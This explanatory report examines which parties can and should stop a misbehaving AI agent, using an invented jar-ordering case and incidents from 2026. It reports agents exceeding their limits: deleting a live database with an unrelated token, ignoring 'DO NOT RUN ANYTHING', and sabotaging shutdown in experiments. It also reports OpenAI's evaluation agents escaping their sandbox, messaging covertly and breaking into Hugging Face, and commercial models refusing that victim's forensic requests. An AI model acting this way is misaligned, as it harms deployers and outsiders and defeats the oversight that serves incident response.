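# Who must contain an AI agent incident: model provider, agent platform, deployer or affected service

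## Which parties stand behind an AI agent that causes harm in someone else's system?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools such as a browser, a command line or another service's interface. It can place orders, change files, send messages and run programs, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. Most companies that use agents get parts of the system from others. One firm supplies the model, a second writes the software that runs it, and a third puts the agent to work, often in systems that belong to a fourth. If the agent does damage, it is often unclear who has to stop it and who has to warn the others.

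An invented case, with no break-in and no intent to harm, shows how the parties are connected. A kitchenware shop buys glass jars from a wholesaler, which accepts orders from its customers' software and has given the shop a key for that purpose. The shop subscribes to an agent service whose agents run on a large AI company's model. On Friday an employee tells the agent to reorder whenever there are fewer than 200 jars in stock. Late on Saturday the wholesaler's system becomes slow to confirm orders. The agent treats each missing confirmation as a failed order and tries again. By the time anyone looks, the wholesaler has 6,000 orders for jars, and its other customers can no longer get their orders through.

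### The path of one order

Each of the 6,000 orders took the same route:

1. The employee's instruction goes to the agent service, which stores it with the shop's settings, such as the tools the agent may use.
2. The service's software combines the instruction, the list of tools and the results of earlier steps into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the AI company's servers. This is the model call.
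3. The model returns text that names a tool and fills in the details: order 50 jars from the wholesaler. So far nothing has happened in the wholesaler's system.
4. The service's software turns that text into a real request to the wholesaler and attaches the shop's key. This is the tool call. The key is a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets its holder act in a system.
5. The wholesaler's system checks the key, accepts it and records an order.
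6. The confirmation, or an error when none arrives, goes back into the prompt, and the software returns to step 2.

The agent service, not the AI company's servers, contacts the wholesaler. It uses the shop's credential, so in the wholesaler's records the flood looks like one customer ordering a great many jars.

### What each party sees and holds

| Role | In the example | Normally sees | Normally holds |
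|---|---|---|---|
| **Model provider**: develops the model and usually serves it to others | The AI company | The text of each model call, the reply, the time and the account | The model, its servers and the customer's account |
| **Agent platform**: its software runs the agent, passing the model's choices to tools and the results back | The agent service | The instruction and each step of the run, including tool calls | The running agent, and often a stored copy of the deployer's credentials |
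| **Deployer**: puts the agent to work and gives it access | The shop | Its own instruction and whatever record the platform displays | The agent's settings and the account with the wholesaler |
| **Affected service**: the agent acts in its system, and the harm appears there | The wholesaler | Incoming requests, the key they carry and the damage | Its own system, including the power to refuse a key |

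The user is the person who types the instruction, in this case an employee of the deployer. Someone who uses an agent for private errands is both user and deployer. The wholesaler's other customers are outsiders, meaning that the incident hurts them but they have no contract with the model provider, the platform or the deployer.

The model provider and the affected service know least about each other. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call this the observability gap. A model provider's logs tie each call to an account but do not show what the agent did in the outside world. The affected service has a record of what the agent did, but cannot tell from it which account made the model calls. In one of their examples, which is close to the jar case, a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's interface, and that company can see the traffic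 but cannot link it to whoever is responsible. The wholesaler in the jar case can identify the shop because every order carries the shop's key, but an agent that only reads public web pages may carry no key. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that human attackers are just as hard to trace, but argue that agents make the problem urgent because they act at machine speed across many systems, even when no operator intends the harm.

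Knowledge of the risks is scattered too. A model's developer knows its weaknesses but not how customers will use it, and the firm that uses the finished system may never hear of those weaknesses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons. Suppliers keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, and some risks arise only when separately built parts interact. The jar flood is an example of the last kind, because a slow confirmation and a retry are each harmless on their own.

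These sources use different terms. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for an intermediary that adapts a model to a particular purpose, and "user" for the firm that uses the result. Chocron and colleagues write of a vendor, an operator and a victim. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses "AI agent" for the coordinating software only, excluding the model and the tools.

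### One company in several roles, several companies in one

The four roles often fall to fewer than four companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI supplies the model, writes the software around it and hosts the virtual computer on which the agent works. The roles are divided in HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build agents for their own office work. HubSpot runs the platform, OpenAI supplies the models, and the business customer fills in the instructions and decides which actions need approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and its customer cannot inspect the model. Divided arrangements are more common, since only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own models, and most of the other products relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini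 families. Nine of the 30 agents let the customer choose among model providers, so even the platform may not know in advance whose model a given agent will use.

When one company fills several of the roles behind an agent, fewer parties are involved on that side, but the affected service is still separate. In July 2026, OpenAI's evaluation of its own models led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was the only company behind the agents. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in its evaluation. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

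Other parties may also be involved. The agent platform may rent its servers from a cloud host. An identity provider, which checks logins and issues access tokens, may sit between the deployer and the affected service. The platform's software may use components from a package registry, a public store of ready-made code, and the agent may load "skills" written by strangers. For this reason, *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) attributes the harm to sequences of steps that no single party designed or controlled from end to end.

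A model's developer and the party running it can also be different, because anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run it without the developer's servers. If a hosting company such as Fireworks AI serves the model, that host receives the calls and keeps the account. If the shop ran such a model on its own computers, no outside company would see the calls, and Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from their tracing scheme.

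### How often the parties differ

The available counts cover AI incidents in general, not agents specifically. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. Developer and deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of cases, and both were unknown in 9.4%. In the rest, a little under half, they were different organisations or only one was known. The 45% includes 41 Tesla crashes and many complaints about social media feeds, where a company runs a product it built. The share is probably lower for agents, which mostly run on someone else's model.

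*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more finely between the parties. The study collected 9,001 incidents up to September 2026 and examined the 1,901 in which a company that provided or deployed the AI system had filed reports with the US securities regulator both before and after the incident. AI models did most of the coding, with human checks. Following the EU's AI Act, the study defines the deployer as whoever used the system under its own authority, and the provider as whoever developed it and offered it under its own name. It adds an upstream provider, the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm came about. Under these definitions, the kitchenware shop is the deployer and the agent platform is the provider. The AI company would be recorded only if the fault lay in its model, and not if it lay in the platform's retry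 software.

The paper does not report how often these roles fell to different organisations. The closest figure comes from a robustness check, which added 53 incidents by counting upstream providers. This small figure is weak evidence of how often another firm's model sits inside a failing product, because the sample leaves out every company that does not file with the regulator. The excluded companies included Anthropic and OpenAI, and OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet.

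The study is more informative about how hard the roles are to assign. Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models code a sample of incidents independently, then measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Over three runs, agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 on who had provided a system but only 0.66 to 0.84 on who had deployed it. Human editors can also differ over who deployed a system. When hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts in April 2026, the AI Incident Database listed both Meta and the hackers as deployers, while the study lists Meta as the provider and the only deployer.

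Companies that only deployed a system were also the least likely to have warned investors about the kind of risk involved. They had done so before 24% of their incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided the system and 38% for those that did both. In their filings, companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. Those filings are written for investors, so the figure does not measure private warnings to victims, but an affected service has little reason to expect to learn of an incident from public documents.

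### Stopping an agent, having a duty to stop it, and paying for the damage

Computer security teams divide the response to an incident into containment, eradication and recovery. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines containment as preventing an incident from expanding. Typical measures are quarantining malicious software, moving an infected computer to an isolated network, or halting a program. Eradication then removes what let the incident happen or persist, such as a breached account or an unpatched flaw. Recovery returns systems to normal. An organisation's policy should state in advance who may disconnect or shut down equipment. The organisation can also authorise its internet or cloud company to act on its behalf, provided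 the contract spells out that authority. In the jar case, refusing the shop's key is containment, correcting the retry rule is eradication, and cancelling the surplus orders is recovery.

Much of this advice is for an organisation defending its own systems, alone or with contractors. An agent incident crosses company boundaries, and Nelson and colleagues observe that responders who coordinate across such boundaries are usually peers with no authority over one another. The wholesaler can ask the agent platform to end the run but cannot order it to. The guide does advise every organisation to keep a channel open for outside reports, including claims that one of its systems is attacking someone else.

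Discussions of responsibility for agents tend to mix three questions: who can stop the agent, who has a duty to stop it, and who pays afterwards. The answer to each can be a different company. The wholesaler can refuse the shop's key in minutes, whether or not a contract requires it to. The platform's cloud host could switch off the servers, which would also stop every other customer's agents, but it may have promised the wholesaler nothing. An insurer might pay for most of the loss but be unable to stop any orders. Even a deployer's ability to stop its own agent needs checking, because Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop the agent for only 20 of their 30 products.

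*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* gives the coordinating software the ultimate responsibility for cleaning up any mess that involves third parties, and the end user the final responsibility for having used the chain of services at all. The first is a duty to repair and the second is closer to blame, but neither settles who must act while the incident is still happening. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that recording a company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make the company responsible for layers it cannot control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software suppliers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, which can undermine it when those users lack practical control. For example, a platform's terms could make a shop answerable for every order even though only the platform can see that the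 agent is stuck in a loop.

Reed and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, hold that accountability makes sense only where a party has both knowledge and control. They would keep the regulated firm that uses the AI primarily responsible, and have regulators consider what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented. That test is sensible for managing risk in advance or sharing out blame, but containment often requires much less knowledge. The wholesaler can refuse the shop's key without understanding why the orders repeat, or even knowing that an agent is placing them. Stopping the run at its source requires knowing which of the platform's many running agents is sending the orders, and the wholesaler has no direct way to find that out.

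## Who can stop the agent, and what does each stop leave undone?

The jar-ordering agent works in a loop of model calls and tool calls, and whoever controls one step can stop the loop there. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that conventional software carries out the model's choices, so revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection works whatever the model produces. But the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator each control only part of the system, and according to Perez, none of them can stop all of it.

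Stops also seem to be uncommon. Perez used language models from two rival laboratories to classify cases from the AI Incident Database, and nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases kept for analysis. Those cases include deepfakes and biased risk scores, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often agents are stopped. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases involving agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means, while cases of informational or economic harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority.

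The speeds in the table are estimates, and they assume that the party already has the information it needs.

| Stop | Scope | Likely speed | Information needed | Harm to innocent users | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** refuses requests | One model call, or all calls from one end user | Seconds, if automatic | The text of the call and a code for the user | Low, if the customer sends such codes | Actions already taken, credentials, the user's other accounts |
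| **Model provider** suspends an account | Every agent behind that account | Minutes to days | Which account made the calls | High, if the account belongs to a platform | Credentials, scheduled jobs, agents that switch models |
| **Model provider** withdraws a model | Everyone who uses the model | Hours | Evidence against the model itself | Very high | The same, plus any downloaded copies |
| **Platform** ends a session | One run | Seconds | Which run it is | Low, apart from half-finished work | Copied credentials, jobs and agents outside the session |
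| **Platform** disables a connector, its ready-made link to an outside service | That link, for one customer or all | Minutes | Which service the agent is harming | Other users of the link | Any other route to the same service |
| **Deployer** ends the run | One run, sometimes all its agents | Seconds, if the control exists | That something is wrong | Low to moderate | The same as for a session |
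| **Deployer** revokes credentials | Everything that uses them | Minutes | Every credential within the agent's reach | The deployer's own software may fail | Credentials it overlooked, data already copied |
| **Affected service** blocks an account or revokes a token | Its own system | Minutes | The account or token behind the requests | The deployer's legitimate work | The agent, which can go elsewhere |
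| **Affected service** limits rates | Requests above a threshold | Immediate, if set beforehand | A sensible threshold | Busy legitimate customers | The agent's access, at a slower pace |
| **Affected service** undoes changes | Data in its own system | Minutes to days | What changed, and an intact earlier copy | Later legitimate changes may disappear | The agent, its access, and stolen data |
| **Host or registry** removes files, jobs or packages | Its own servers | Hours | Where the material is | High, if it closes a whole account | Copies elsewhere |

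### What a model provider's halt reaches

The model provider can stop the agent earliest. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for customers that build on its models, describes a check that runs before the model's reply goes out. If the check fails, the customer receives no text, so an agent has no next action to carry out. OpenAI can also block a user's safety identifier after a clear violation. The customer attaches this code to each request to show which end user it comes from. Every later request with that code fails, and OpenAI currently has no way to unblock a single identifier.

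User identifiers largely determine who else loses access when a provider blocks a user. When OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above a set threshold, it may temporarily cut off only the user concerned if the customer sends identifiers. Otherwise it may cut off the customer's entire organisation. If an agent service with hundreds of shops as clients sent no identifiers, one shop's activity could stop the agents of every shop. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes the same arrangement for a gateway, a service that connects one application to models from several companies, and it covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A blocked user may still return by opening a new account, which OpenAI reminds its customers to prevent.

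A provider has to notice the problem before it can act. OpenAI uses automated systems to find potentially harmful activity, then assesses the accounts or conversations they flag. This may catch an agent writing malicious code, but it would probably miss the jar flood, because each model call contains an ordinary request for 50 jars and the harm occurs in the wholesaler's overloaded system.

Withdrawing a model is the provider's least selective way to stop an agent. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

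A model provider that refuses an agent's next call does not necessarily end the agent's run. A platform that works with several providers can send the same prompt to another provider's model, which can continue from the same point. This can happen without anyone intending to evade the halt, because software designed to survive outages may treat a refusal like any other error and try the next model on its list. A provider that wants to stop the agent entirely therefore has to tell the platform why it refused.

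When an open-weight model runs on someone else's computers, its developer cannot suspend the user's account or refuse requests. The developer can remove the files from its download page, but existing copies keep working. A hosting company that serves the model can block requests as any provider could, but its customer can take the same files to another host.

In October 2026, an attacker broke into the systems of Railway, a company that runs other firms' applications and databases on its servers. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) cites the security firm Wiz for the finding that the attacker used "abliterated" models, whose files someone has altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. The models' original developers could not have switched them off. Railway did ask AI providers to revoke keys that the attacker might have stolen from its customers, according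 to *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026). That request involved the providers as potential victims protecting their own services.

### Ending the run

The platform and the deployer are closer to the agent, and either may be able to end its session. The platform can also disable a connector while the session continues. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which take away permissions or tools. Disabling the wholesaler connector is a soft stop. The shop's agent can still finish its other work, but it can also still reach the wholesaler if it can run commands and has the wholesaler's key in a file.

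Products differ in how selectively a customer can stop agents. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the products in their index, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, even though these agents can run unattended. On some business platforms, a customer can only stop all agents at once or take the deployment down. With two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and the one from Browser Use, a user cannot easily intervene after submitting a task until the agent finishes. These findings date from the end of 2025 and are based on public documents, so some products may have controls that their makers did not describe.

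Telling an agent to stop may not stop it, because the message goes into the prompt as more text for the model to process. Perez cites experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. The scenarios were artificial, and Perez notes that they show such behaviour is possible, not that it is common. The opposite failure occurred in one documented case, when an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter.

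Stopping an agent abruptly can cause problems of its own. If the platform ends a session while the agent is moving records from one database to another, some records may be duplicated and others lost. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where operators have to shut equipment down in a set order because cutting the power can cause the accident they want to prevent. The comparison doesn't fit most office agents well, but a deployer should know which tasks it can safely interrupt.

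### Revoking access

Revoking a credential stops more than ending a session does, because it disables every copy of the credential. The deployer can revoke credentials it issued or requested, and the affected service can refuse any credential for its own system.

GitHub, where developers store and share code, extends this power to outsiders. GitHub's *Revocation* documents an interface through which anyone who finds exposed GitHub tokens can submit up to 1,000 at a time without logging in. GitHub (2025) said at launch that it revokes valid tokens automatically and emails their owners. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) added support for tokens that applications use on a person's behalf, a type that agents often hold. GitHub cannot reactivate a revoked token, so legitimate software that relied on it stays broken until the owner creates a new one. The person reporting must also have the token itself,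 so a company that sees only strange traffic cannot use the interface.

Replacing a credential does not always revoke the old one. Datta warns customers of the database company Prisma that creating a new connection string, which contains the database password, leaves the old string working. A deployer in a hurry could issue new credentials and see its own software running again without having cut off the agent's access.

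Revoking a stolen credential does not take back what the attacker has already copied, as the October attack on Railway shows. The first exploit came at 07:28 UTC on October 20, and an alert reached an engineer six and a half hours later. At 17:28 Railway revoked and replaced the stolen credential. It believed it had contained the attack and reopened builds, the process that turns customers' code into running software. Railway did not yet know that the attacker had copied its internal source code and could search it for other ways in. It needed another sixteen hours to evict the attacker completely.

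By then narrow measures were no longer enough. Railway halted builds for all customers a second time, and on the evening of October 21 it invalidated every user session and token. Builds did not return for all plans until late the next day. According to Cooper and colleagues, the attacker decrypted secrets from no more than 1.85% of customer workspaces, so most of the people who lost their builds and logins had probably lost no secrets. But Railway could not safely have spared them without knowing exactly what the attacker held.

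### Limits, reversals and clean-up

A service can limit the rate of requests without knowing who is behind them. If the wholesaler had capped each customer at ten orders an hour, it would have accepted a few hundred jar orders over the weekend instead of 6,000. The cap would also have inconvenienced a restaurant chain ordering for thirty branches, and it would have done nothing against an agent that could cause damage with one request.

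The wholesaler could also cancel the surplus orders, but if it left the shop's key active, the agent would keep ordering. It might also treat each cancellation as another failed order and place the order again.

An agent can also leave material on the systems of companies that neither supplied it nor were its target. Fortune (2026) reported that during the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents used an account on one outside service as a relay and another account to store data. Only the owners of such accounts, or the companies running the services, can clear them out. Similarly, a package registry can withdraw a harmful package to prevent new downloads, but it cannot remove the package from computers that already have it.

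A host that acts too broadly can do more harm than the agent. In February 2026 an automated anti-abuse system at Railway, a hosting company, wrongly terminated legitimate customers' applications, affecting about 3% of its fleet and taking some databases offline (Moore and Over, 2026, *Incident Report*). Three months later Google suspended several cloud accounts, including Railway's. Railway's chief executive blamed the suspension for taking the company's network control plane offline, in a post reproduced in Backlist's *Railway outage postmortem* (2026). Railway's customers lost service because of a decision about Railway's account, and the company apologised to them on its community forum for a major interruption. Neither case began with a runaway agent, but a host that suspends a large account to stop one would be taking the same risk.

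### A copied key, a scheduled job and a second agent

Suppose the jar-ordering agent has done three more things before anyone notices the flood. It has copied the wholesaler's key into a file on a server that the shop rents from a hosting company. It has scheduled a short script on that server that uses the copied key to order 50 jars every hour. It has also started a second agent, in a separate session on the same platform, which uses the shop's email account to ask the wholesaler about missing confirmations.

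| Stop | Copied key | Scheduled job | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider blocks the shop's identifier | Still works | Keeps ordering | Stops, unless the platform switches models |
| Platform or shop ends the first session | Still works | Keeps ordering | Keeps emailing |
| Platform disables the wholesaler connector | Still works | Keeps ordering | Keeps emailing |
| Platform ends all the shop's sessions | Still works | Keeps ordering | Stops |
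| Shop or wholesaler revokes the key | Useless | Keeps running, but every order fails | Keeps emailing |
| Hosting company deletes the file and the job | This copy is gone, but the key works elsewhere | Gone | Keeps emailing |

No single action stops all three. The script needs no model and runs outside the platform, so it keeps running whatever the model provider does and even after every session ends. Revoking the key protects the wholesaler's order system at once, but the emails continue until someone ends the second session or closes the mail connection. The failed job also remains a risk, because the orders will start again if the shop later saves its new key in the same file.

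The result would be different if the scheduled job were itself an agent. *Operate with confidence* (Eubank, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that Supabase, a database company, offers its customers for checking their systems. Customers can schedule these prompts as a Claude routine, a Codex task or a Cursor automation. Such a job calls a model each time it runs, so the provider's block would stop it, but the schedule could remain and the job could resume once the provider lifted the block. Perez notes that, in general, a halted system leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and that a clean stop has to close each of them in turn.

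Revocation comes first because it stops further damage even if nobody has found the script. The platform then has to list every session the agent started, and the shop has to search every machine the agent could reach. The wholesaler can handle revocation alone, but it can't see those sessions or machines.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026 an agent did its damage before anyone could have used any of these halts. The deployer was PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It was using the coding tool Cursor, the agent platform, whose agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 from Anthropic, the model provider. PocketOS kept its data at Railway, the affected service.

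In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how an agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential did not match. It found a Railway token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and required only one request, with no confirmation step. The backups stored with the volume also disappeared from view, and the newest copy PocketOS could recover by itself was three months old.

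The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, though one report puts it a day later. Crane's post, shown with the date April 25 in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), says it happened "yesterday afternoon" and later calls the day Friday. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* also gives April 24. ABC News's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) implies Saturday by describing Sunday as the day after the incident. That cannot be right, because renters were already arriving on Saturday morning to collect cars for which the rental firms had no bookings.

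OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry in an incident monitor, gives the length of the outage as 30 hours, an often-repeated figure that also needs correcting. In Crane's post, 30 hours is the time that had passed when he wrote, and Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, and Crane had spent the day helping customers rebuild recent bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He announced the full recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion.

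To stop the agent in time, Anthropic would have had to recognise from the text of one tool call that a volume identifier belonged to a live system. Railway received a request that carried a valid token and looked like any other deletion. Someone at PocketOS would have had to be watching and react within seconds. After the deletion, ending the session or revoking the token could prevent further damage but could not restore any bookings.

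Limits set beforehand could have prevented the loss, but each of them failed or was missing. PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Crane says that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions. He also recalls a December 2025 incident in which a Cursor agent acknowledged a user's message, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands. After the deletion, Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain, and it listed the rules it had broken. Because that list is also model output, it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, but it does suggest that the rules were in the prompt and did not prevent the deletion request.

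The token had far more power than its purpose required. Crane had created it to manage web domains and did not know that it could delete data. In Crane's account, Railway offered no way to restrict a token to particular operations or environments. Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), lists narrower types of token, including one for a single project, but acknowledges that the process did not make the right choice obvious. In both accounts, Railway's API deleted the volume immediately. Someone who deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

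Railway rescued PocketOS because it could undo the deletion. It keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and both Crane and Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the company restored the data within 30 minutes of the two getting in touch. Yet Crane had sent the chief executive a public message on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Crane's post about the incident quotes a reply to that message, but then complains that the chief executive had not responded publicly. Whatever the reason for this contradiction, the restoration came about two days after the deletion, and the rental firms suffered most of the harm in between.

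The agent acted in Railway's system, but Railway lost little. The loss fell on the deployer, PocketOS, the rental firms that relied on it, and their customers at the counter. The rental firms had no say in PocketOS's choice of agent or token and no way to stop the agent. Railway has since given its software interface the same 48-hour delay as its dashboard. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no comparable statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

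There are other cases like PocketOS. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, according to the headline of TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. In July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer's backups saved only part of the data.

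## Who contained the agent incidents of July 2026?

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in. Three incidents that came to light in July 2026 lasted much longer, so they better show who stops an agent. In each case, an organisation was testing how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, and some of the agents acted in systems unrelated to the test.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during exercises built by Irregular, a company that designs security tests. In a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. No model provider stopped any of these attacks while it was under way.

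| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents active in outside systems** | July 9 to 13 | At various times from January | July 25 to 28 |
| **First to detect** | Hugging Face | PyPI's automatic checks for one package, Anthropic's review for the rest | People on GitHub, then AISI's security monitoring |
| **Who stopped the attack** | Hugging Face, on July 13 | PyPI removed the package, one agent stopped by itself, and nobody stopped the rest | AISI, on July 28 |
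| **Tester's time from alert to first halt** | Five and a half hours | Same day | About an hour |
| **When the tester told those affected** | July 20 for Hugging Face | July 27, with one organisation not yet reached on July 30 | Before its public report, at least for GitHub |
| **Public disclosure** | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | July 30 | By August 4 |

### Warnings inside OpenAI

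OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, without direct internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards it applies to its customers' agents. The agents could reach one shared server, which supplied software packages. OpenAI hosted this server itself, using JFrog's Artifactory software.

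According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, agents began leaving each other messages on that server in May, and by May 26 they were using it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team saw an agent doing both around that time. The company concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that weaknesses in how it escalated such early signs contributed to the incident.

On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw its agents using the package server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before, and they kept using it so heavily that it failed late on July 4.

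Responders investigating the outage on July 5 found evidence of the break-in. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and brought a rebuilt server online early on July 6. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog that day. Evaluations resumed on July 7, and at 00:06 UTC on July 8 agents reached the internet again by another route.

OpenAI had repaired the server, but it sent the same kind of agent back to the same tasks, some of which were probably impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although the June 27 responders had identified it. OpenAI had both the knowledge and the control that Reed and colleagues require for accountability, but different people had each.

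### Hugging Face cuts off the agents

According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents obtained their first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11. By early Sunday they had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13. That was about 58 hours after the agents stole the first secret. By then the security team had cut the agents' network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

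Hugging Face could have reacted sooner. Noze reports that several of its security tools produced alerts during the attack, but the alerts did not rise in priority and nobody connected them in time. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and connect related ones finally exposed the break-in. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

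Hugging Face then closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers, and revoked and replaced the stolen credentials. It had to do all the repair work itself. It also reported the attack to law enforcement and, on July 16, published a disclosure advising all its users to replace their access tokens. It did not yet know whose agents had attacked it or which model they used. An affected service can therefore contain a serious attack without the provider's help, as long as it controls the systems under attack.

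Some of the slowdown before July 13 was unrelated to Hugging Face's defences. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on July 11, 3,892 on July 12 and 1,130 on July 13. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment around the start of July 12, including those of every central coordinator they had identified, but they do not know why. If those runs had continued, Hugging Face might have faced a much busier attack on July 12 and 13.

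### The models that refused to help the victim

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the providers' safety systems blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and code. Noze names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both from Anthropic. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers.

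The refusals could have delayed containment as well as the later investigation. Unless a company replaces all its credentials, it has to know which ones were stolen to revoke them. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and according to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after using GLM-5.2 to work out how the agents encoded their data. The company had also begun replacing other credentials as a precaution.

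An automatic refusal relies on the text of a single model call, and a request to explain an attack contains much the same text as a request to carry one out. The provider has to know something about the customer to tell them apart. OpenAI gives approved security teams wider use of its models, and it had admitted Hugging Face to this programme by July 21 (OpenAI, 2026), eight days after the attack ended.

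Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advises other companies to choose and test a capable model they can run themselves before they need it. Doing so also avoids sending stolen credentials and attack data to another company. But Hugging Face is an AI company with its own servers and specialists. A firm the size of PocketOS would probably need a provider that can approve an emergency request within hours, and Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no such arrangement.

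### Ten days to shut down the models

OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public post. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to a group of research servers and read 956 stored secrets. Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model from the one that had led the attack on Hugging Face. They regained control of the package server with key material that earlier agents had left in its storage. Even if OpenAI had halted every earlier agent on July 13, later agents could still have used that material.

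On July 20 the responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research sandboxes' outbound network access. The same day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, which is how OpenAI discovered that its agents were the attackers. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts this from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

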